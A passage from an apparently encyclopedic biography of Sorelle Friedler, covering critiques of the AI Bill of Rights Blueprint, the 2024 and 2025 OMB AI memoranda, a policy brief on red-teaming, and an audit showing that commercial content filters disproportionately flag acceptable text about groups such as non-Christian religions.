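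Venkatasubramanian replied that OSTP had no power to do more. Its staff could not even talk to regulators without lawyers present. If they had held out for something with the force of law, he said, "this might never have happened". He hoped that agencies, states and companies would each take up parts of it. When a Senate staffer asked about legislation, Friedler similarly said that Congress would need many bills, on privacy, transparency and particular sectors. She also pointed to agencies that were using their existing powers. Several had made commitments alongside the Blueprint, including a promise of federal guidance on tenant screening.

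A paper of this kind has led to law before. An audience member recalled a 1973 federal advisory report on computerized records, which Congress followed with the Privacy Act of 1974. The Blueprint cites that report as a forerunner.

In the meantime, everything depended on the agencies, and Engler found their efforts uneven, with very little on insurance or access to education. Their powers also vary. Engler told Hendrix that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can act against an employer that uses discriminatory screening software but not against the company that sells it. Venkatasubramanian answered that the Labor Department can set rules for firms with federal contracts. That power matters, but an employer without such a contract could ignore all eight steps above as long as its tool did not break existing law.

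### Room for law enforcement and national security

The same disclaimer allows exceptions for the police and the security services. For example, giving notice "may not be appropriate" where it would expose police sources or methods. National security and defense agencies follow their own policies, which the Blueprint can inform "where feasible".

Harlan Yu, who directs Upturn, a technology and justice nonprofit, told the Brookings audience that he was "extremely troubled" by this, because these are the areas where people most need protection. Upturn had already objected in writing to what looked like a "softer set of rules", according to The Nexus of Privacy's *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"*. Greco found this the most disappointing part of the document. He feared that an explicit exemption would embolden agencies already used to escaping scrutiny, and noted that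 four amendments in the original Bill of Rights exist to restrain this kind of power.

Friedler was on stage for both comments and did not respond. The disclaimer partly answers them by saying that these agencies remain subject to the courts and to existing privacy and civil liberties rules. But Greco's lineup case shows how little the courts may see. In his October interview, Venkatasubramanian largely conceded the problem, saying that investigative tools raise well-known concerns and have very little governance around them. He called the subject a work in progress.

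Yu suggested that the politics of the time required such a disclaimer for the document to be published at all. This seems plausible, though nobody from OSTP confirmed it. The exemption still fits badly with the rest of the text, which lists predictive policing and real-time facial recognition among the systems it covers and cites the Oakland study as evidence of harm.

### Too wide a reach

Other critics thought that OSTP was including too much. The dispute began with the request for information on biometrics, which defined biometrics by their effects on people. Venkatasubramanian recalled that many people were upset because OSTP had not used their definition. He did not name them, but the respondents included Clearview AI, Microsoft and the biometrics industry's trade association, as well as civil rights groups. In his view, people fight over definitions because they have a stake in the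 outcome. Some people in the government also initially thought the project was too negative about technology. He answered that seat belts do not make cars worse.

He defended the broad scope by arguing that the term "AI" is too vague to base regulation on. A company can call logistic regression, a simple statistical method, AI when it wants to sell a product, and deny that it is AI when someone asks questions. Engler agreed, and added that many of the models that decide on mortgages and car loans are quite simple. He noted that the European Union had been negotiating its AI Act for over a year and still had no final definition of AI. Friedler made the same case more briefly at Brookings, saying that the technical choices inside a system change quickly, so the Blueprint focuses on how the system affects people.

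This is a good reason not to define AI, but somebody still has to decide when a possible effect on a person's opportunities is "meaningful". The scope is also broad, covering a spreadsheet that ranks job applicants as much as a neural network. This breadth has little effect on companies while the document is only advice. A binding rule with the same scope would need a clearer boundary, and the companies that objected to the definition of biometrics would have much more reason to fight over it.

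## Policy and research work since 2023

After leaving the White House in December 2022, Friedler returned to Haverford but kept working on policy. She was a senior policy fellow at Data & Society from June to December 2023 and became an affiliate there again in 2024. That year she also joined two advisory boards, at the Electronic Privacy Information Center and at the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' Center for Civil Rights and Technology. In October 2024, three months after becoming a full professor, she became a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings. In August 2025 she became chair of the Association for Computing Machinery's U.S. Technology Policy Committee, which, according to ACM, offers nonpartisan technical advice to Congress, the administration and the courts. In September 2025, her CV listed all of these posts except the 2023 fellowship as current. Brookings published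 an article by Friedler, Emma Lurie and Danaé Metaxa on October 26, 2026.

Much of this work is advising legislators. Friedler spoke to committees of the Maryland and California legislatures in 2023 and 2024, and in June 2024 she gave the US House AI Task Force a closed briefing. She has also informally advised the offices of six US senators. In March 2025 she and Marc Aidinoff published *Analogies for AI Policymaking* with the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. She had used an analogy herself in 2022, when she defended the Blueprint by comparing it to product safety. The comparison is imperfect because a hiring tool, unlike a faulty heater that endangers any household, can work well for most applicants and fail one group, so a test of average performance could miss the problem.

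She has also continued her technical research. In 2023 she and her co-authors published studies of racial disparities in access to polling places in Florida and North Carolina, and of the energy and carbon costs of fine-tuning BERT, a language model. She has also worked on finding connections to add to a social network so that information reaches people more equally. In 2025 she and her co-authors proposed "feature responsiveness scores", explanations meant to help people who receive an unfavorable decision find out what they could change.

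### From the Blueprint to binding rules

The Blueprint was only advice, but within 18 months much of it had become binding on federal agencies. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces how this happened. Friedler has a stake in this account because she co-wrote the Blueprint and contributed to the first of the two memoranda, but she and Selbst quote the documents side by side, which makes the borrowing easy to see.

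In 2020, an executive order from President Trump set out nine principles for federal use of AI and required agencies to publish inventories of their systems. Congress then told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which manages the internal operations of the government, to write guidance for agencies. OMB had not done so by 2022, when Congress repeated the instruction. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required OMB to set minimum practices for government systems that affect people's rights or safety, drawing on the Blueprint and on a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OMB released a 26-page draft two days later, so it must have been working on one already. It released the final memorandum on March 28, 2024.

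In its memo, OMB named the harms that agencies had to manage, taking most of the list from the Blueprint. It could have followed the NIST framework more closely. Under that framework, each organization decides how much risk it will accept, so one with a high tolerance can follow the framework and change very little. OMB required agencies to test a system under realistic conditions, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. If an agency could not meet the minimum practices, it had to stop using the system. Each agency also had to appoint a chief AI officer to oversee this work.

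The memo also replaced the Blueprint's vague scope with a more definite one. It covered a system only if the output was a "principal basis" for a decision or action, and it listed uses that agencies had to presume were covered. These included law enforcement risk assessments, although the Blueprint had allowed exceptions for the police. No model was too simple to count as AI under the memo, so the definition included logistic regression, which the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to estimate patients' risks.

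Friedler commented on OMB's draft memo while at Data & Society. In *How the AI Executive Order and OMB memo introduce accountability for artificial intelligence*, Friedler, Haven and Chen (2023) welcomed both documents but warned that Congress still needed to put the protections into law. In their December *Response to OMB's Artificial Intelligence Draft Memorandum*, Friedler and Chen (2023) praised the list of presumed uses and the minimum practices and urged OMB to keep them, which it did.

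### What the 2025 replacement kept

The warning about Congress soon proved justified. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025 and told OMB to rewrite the memo, and the replacement appeared on April 3. But the new administration could not drop the subject, because Congress had required by statute this kind of guidance, the public inventories, and some attention to civil rights. The administration kept more than the law required.

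| | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, with extra duties for the first | A single "high-impact" category |
| Testing, impact assessments, monitoring, appeals | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to stop using a system that falls short | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to people harmed by a decision | Yes | No |
| Option to opt out of an AI decision | Yes | No |
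| Discrimination | Reduce unlawful discrimination, harmful bias and losses of equity | Look for effects that may break civil rights law, and make "appropriate mitigations" |
| Presumed uses | Include election systems and many uses in education | Omit both |

If a federal agency uses a model to help decide who gets a housing benefit, both memos require it to test the model first and let a rejected applicant appeal. Under the second memo, the agency no longer has to tell her that a model contributed to the rejection. She could look for the system in the agency's public inventory, but only if she already suspected that one existed. The Blueprint's example of the client who lost home care shows how easily a person can be left not knowing what to challenge, which makes an appeal much less useful.

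The change on discrimination may matter more. The 2024 memo covered harmful bias whether or not it was already illegal. The 2025 memo never uses the words "bias" or "equity". In a separate executive order, Trump declared that disparate impact, the doctrine behind Friedler's 2014 paper, "violates our Constitution". Friedler and Selbst replied that this misstates current law. Disparate impact matters especially for algorithms, which can produce large gaps between groups without anyone intending them. An agency that accepts the president's view could find such a gap and conclude that it doesn't need to fix it.

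The memo shrank from about 14,700 words to 9,700, and Friedler and Selbst could not always tell whether a sentence was cut for policy reasons or to save space. For example, the first memo called for agencies that could not measure a benefit to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. The second calls for a comparison with existing agency processes, with much less detail.

Even so, they were more struck by how much survived. They attribute this to a practical need for an "intermediate instrument", a document that turns broad principles into tasks. In 2024, agencies reported more than 2,000 uses of AI, from detecting invasive bullfrogs to assessing veterans' risk of suicide. OMB cannot write a rule for each use, but if it issued only principles, every agency would have to work out for itself what to do.

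Canada addressed the same problem with a questionnaire about a system and its risks. Officials' answers produce a score that determines how much review the system needs. Precautions lower the score, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. The American memos make several practices mandatory. Friedler and Selbst did not say which approach is better. The American one has an obvious gap. An agency could complete every step and still run a poor system, because OMB mostly checks whether the agency followed the procedures and has little basis for judging the results.

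The continuity may also have simpler causes, some of which they acknowledge. Officials who worked on AI in earlier administrations were back in the White House in 2025, and nobody wanted to write a memo from scratch and take public comments on it again. Agencies may also behave differently under similar memos, because each agency's chief AI officer can waive the minimum practices. How strictly the rule about shutting down noncompliant systems applies therefore depends on that officer. The memos also apply to private companies only if they supply the government.

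Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI*, made the case for continuity to a wider audience that August. They identified five areas on which the first Trump, Biden and second Trump administrations agreed, including rules for high-impact systems and public reporting. They also listed two disagreements, over equity protections and notice to individuals, which are among the protections that matter most to people affected by a decision.

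### Red-teaming and AI safety

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail, for instance by coaxing a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions. The White House promoted it heavily in 2023 and announced a public red-teaming challenge that May. In October, five days before Biden's executive order, Friedler and four co-authors published a Data & Society policy brief titled *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*. As its subtitle indicates, the brief recommends ways to use red-teaming rather than rejecting it.

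The title's claim is easy to defend. A red team can show that a system can fail in a certain way, but not how often it does so in ordinary use or whether the failure affects some groups more than others. Finding the failure also does not by itself help people already harmed. They need notice and a way to appeal, which the OMB memo tried to provide.

But red-teaming is hard to replace for rare and severe failures. If one answer in a million would help somebody make a chemical weapon, a survey of typical answers will almost certainly miss it, and an appeals process would come far too late. So how much weight red-teaming deserves depends on which harms most worry a regulator.

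Friedler co-wrote *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) with three Haverford undergraduates and Danaé Metaxa of the University of Pennsylvania. The paper lists novel chemical weapons, dangerous actions by robots and influence operations among the risks that researchers have identified, and notes that some harms have already happened, including suicide and the creation of child sexual abuse material. It describes filtering the output of AI systems as necessary, but raises the concern that the focus on blocking harmful text could lead companies to block legitimate writing too.

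### Testing the filters on movies and television

The first test of this idea was a 2024 audit, subtitled "Can ChatGPT Write Your Favorite TV Show?", by Yaaseen Mahomed, Friedler, Metaxa and two others. They ran summaries of 1,392 television episodes through OpenAI's content filter, which flagged many of them, including some from shows rated PG.

Proebsting and colleagues extended the audit to five filters, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Jigsaw, plus Llama Guard, which is built on Meta's Llama model. They asked whether the filters wrongly block text about some groups more often than other text. The audit worked as follows:

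1. Collect about 544,000 short texts, mostly online comments, and about 24,000 texts closer to what people ask generative AI to write. Most of the second set were movie plots and television synopses.
2. Decide which texts are acceptable. For the comments and an OpenAI data set, the researchers used existing human labels. For movies and television they used age ratings, and counted anything rated PG-13 or TV-14 or below as acceptable.
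3. Tag each text with any of nine identity groups it concerns, such as women, LGBT people or people with disabilities. When they checked their word-based tagging against human labels, it was at least 93% accurate for every group.
4. Run every text through every filter and look only at mistakes on acceptable texts.

For filters that give a yes-or-no answer, their measure of speech suppression for a group i is

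Pr(flagged | acceptable, about group i) / Pr(flagged | acceptable).

A value of 1 means the filter wrongly flags texts about the group at the average rate. Anthropic's filter wrongly flagged about 8% of the acceptable texts in the second set, but about 25% of those about men, which gives a ratio of about 3. For filters that return a score instead of an answer, the researchers divided the group's median score by the overall median.

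These were the worst results for each filter on the second set:

| Filter | Group with the worst result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (yes-or-no answers) | Men | 5.05 |
| Google | Non-Christian religions | 3.58 |
| Anthropic | Men | 2.96 |
| Llama Guard | Non-Christian religions | 2.35 |
| Jigsaw | Men | 1.22 |

Jigsaw's low figure is encouraging because its developers have worked on this problem for years. Its worst result on the comments was also fairly low, at 1.58 for texts about LGBT people.

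The surprising results for men may reflect the data more than the filters. In the second set, 384 of the 784 texts about men came from the OpenAI data set, compared with 400 of the 3,114 about women. The OpenAI texts include hate, threats and sexual content, and are probably harder to judge than Wikipedia plot summaries. The average error rate combines both kinds of text, so a group with a larger share of the hard ones will look worse. Proebsting and colleagues reported that the overall trends held across individual data sets, but their regression did not separate the OpenAI texts from the movies. The results also depend on the measure used. OpenAI's filter returns scores as well as answers, and by its scores women were the worst-affected group, with a ratio of 1.88.

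The finding about non-Christian religions is more solid. They were the only group for which the regression showed suppression by every filter, after controlling for the other identity tags, text length, the presence of slurs and which of the two sets a text came from. A text about a non-Christian religion had about three times the odds of being wrongly flagged by OpenAI's filter, nearly four times by Anthropic's and more than five times by Llama Guard.

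The reasons for the flags often matched stereotypes. The filters tended to associate disability with self-harm and non-Christian religions with hate, and they flagged texts about both gay and straight people as sexual. The identity words themselves are part of the cause. The researchers could isolate their effect with a data set that inserts different words into the same short phrases. OpenAI had trained its filter on phrases of this kind, and its wrongful flags had almost disappeared for most groups, but the ratio for LGBT people was still 3.59. The researchers also read samples of the mistakes and found that, among the comments, most of the filters tended to make mistakes on political arguments. In the movie and television set, the most common problem was violence that a 13-year-old can see in a theater.

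This audit counts only text that was wrongly blocked, so a filter could do well on it while letting through a great deal of abuse. The researchers acknowledged the tension between blocking harmful text and allowing everything else. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a separate audit of five commercial filters, measured both kinds of error and traced them to the filters' heavy reliance on identity words. The filters flagged people who were reclaiming a slur or arguing against hate, and missed hateful messages that avoided those words. Making a filter stricter or more lenient would therefore reduce one error but increase the other, while better handling of context could reduce both.

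The age ratings are a reasonable standard for stories because the companies already require users to be at least 13, although a company might have good reasons to be stricter. The exact figures date quickly because AI companies often update their models and filters, so they are better evidence that this problem keeps recurring than of how any one filter performs today.

The paper won a best paper award at an ACM conference on equity and access in November 2025. Metaxa and Friedler have a $200,000 Ford Foundation grant for 2025 and 2026 to provide technical support for civil rights audits of AI.
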